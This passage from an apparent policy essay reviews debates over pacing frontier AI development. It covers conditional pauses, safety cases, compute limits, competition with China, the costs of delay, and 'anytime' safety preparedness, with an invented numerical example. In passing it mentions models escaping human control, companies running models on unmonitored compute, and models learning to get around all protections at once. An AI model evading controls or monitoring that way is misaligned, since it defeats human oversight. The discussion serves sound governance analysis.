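Many critics want much more. Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50. After the second essay, Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) revised the 50 to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that Claude would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 84 days.

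Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is worth having, partly as practice. But he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, objects to an assumption behind the whole plan. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he thinks Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doesn't expect them to do so for superintelligence.

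### Who decides that safety is ready?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three "security factors": progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold capability back. A conditional rule needs the last two even when safety research is going well, because a developer that can stop but can't measure the danger doesn't know when to stop or restart.

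Developers usually try to show that a model is ready with a *safety case*, an argument that it won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Strictly requiring a safety case would therefore stop development altogether. Westover instead expects companies to carry on much as before, but with official approval, because the pressure to continue will be strong and the judgments will be confusing and controversial.

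Westover also thinks the rule may stop development too late. A driver who plans to brake at the edge of a cliff has to know where the edge is and how well the brakes work. Holding back a dangerous model also does nothing about other risks, such as people stealing a company's research methods and using them less carefully.

Limiting computing power avoids having to judge whether a model is safe, but someone has to choose the limit, and Larsen and Dean doubt that the year it gains would be enough. A limit may therefore work better for gaining time until people can write convincing safety cases than for replacing those cases.

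OpenAI's leaders have also called for conditions. Altman told the UN Security Council in November that developers should put off training unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as developers showed their safeguards were sufficient.

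Downes (2026) points out in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal refers to perplexity as a measure of progress, and thinks the plan amounts to having no limits. Perplexity also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. Parekh notes that OpenAI proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement.

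In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects mainly to self-policing. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei wrote his first essay, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. By his second essay, it had gone public, and its share price had recently dipped below the initial offer price. The Straits Times attributed the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone to investor pressure.

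Outside evaluators help only if they are independent and can show their evidence. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment of the company, published in November, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it will apply to nearly every assessment of how fast a company is improving its models.

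Lifland therefore supports giving the government the power to block models, even though he expects bitter disputes about how it uses that power. He thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. Regulators would also need to know how companies use their chips. A company could promise not to use a new model for research and then use it for research on computers that nobody monitors. To make this harder, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies report how they divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, and that auditors check the reports.

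### Developers outside the rule

If only some developers accept the rule, the capability date is when the first developer reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a careful company could reach it in year 6, a competitor outside the rule will reach it in year 8, and safety will be ready in year 9. The careful company waits, so the rule moves the capability date from year 6 to year 8. The margin is still negative because safety isn't ready until year 9.

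This is why much of the debate concerns China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic". Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, because the US lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he wants.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about what the United States can do alone. He argues that the country's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. Both arguments suggest that a slowdown would shrink the US lead less than it seems, but the lead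 would still be too short for research that takes decades.

A company can also make its pause depend on what its competitors do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Scott Alexander's objections to one company pausing alone apply only to a strawman. Irving defends a version in which one company stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

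Irving doesn't think a conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop if others do, is easier to get than a unilateral one. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions, which companies tend not to do. It would get clearer evidence by stopping now and seeing who follows.

### What waiting costs

Delay harms people who would have benefited from AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He rejects a pause for this reason and because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

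Some critics think even a temporary halt could do lasting harm. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on momentum. If a pause frightened investors, AI might advance only as fast as chips improve. The author thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also calls a full pause a blunder, because development could resume later under worse conditions. Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing but complains that no one knows what it would mean in practice.

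Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development, once paused, would never restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she compares it to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again (KatjaGrace, 2026). If the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. Her argument against a permanent halt is convincing, but a collapse in investment could still delay development by years. This risk is greater with a conditional rule than with a fixed pause, because investors can't tell how long the rule will halt development.

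An AI company can also give safety work more resources without slowing capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying capability. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

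The result depends on the assumption that more computing power produces more knowledge about safety. That is reasonable for experiments on models, but not for theoretical work that depends on a few people having the right ideas. A 51% chance of catastrophe is also far too high to call the safeguards ready.

### Having something ready at every date

Safety researchers can also prepare in case powerful AI arrives before their work is finished. Computer scientists call an algorithm *anytime* if it can give a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it, and a better one the longer it runs. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the company's approach as "anytime" because powerful AI might arrive very soon. The paper concentrates on protections that developers could quickly add to their current methods for building models.

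The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues call their version "anytime preparedness". They want to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could also block another AI's actions when it predicted that they were too likely to cause harm. Building one from scratch could take a long time, so in the meantime they would adapt existing models to do part of the job.

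An invented example shows how this changes the effect of a late schedule. One team has a package of protections that removes 25% of the risk after a year and another five percentage points each year after that. A second team is working on a single solution, due in year 8, that will remove 90% of the risk once it is finished and none before.

| Dangerous capability arrives | Package, on schedule | Single solution, on schedule | Package, slip factor 1.6 | Single solution, slip factor 1.6 |
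|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 35% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Year 8 | 60% | 90% | 45% | 0% |
| Year 13 | 85% | 90% | 61% | 90% |

If capability arrives in year 8, the first team loses 15 percentage points to the slip factor and the second team loses everything. The planning fallacy therefore does much less harm to the anytime approach, which depends less on any single finish date.

Maintaining a package of protections for today's models means giving up some of the best outcomes. Protections that fit these models leave out ideas that would require a different kind of AI. A team that has to keep its package up to date also has fewer people for research that might take decades. The package could become useless if developers changed how they build AI, or if models learned to get around all its parts at once. Bengio and his colleagues reduce the first problem by working on quick and slow projects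 at the same time, but each project then gets fewer people.

A package can also be available at every date without ever being good enough. In the example, a developer whose dangerous model arrives in year 3 can remove about a third of the risk at once. Under a conditional rule, somebody would still have to decide whether the remaining two thirds was acceptable or whether the model had to wait.
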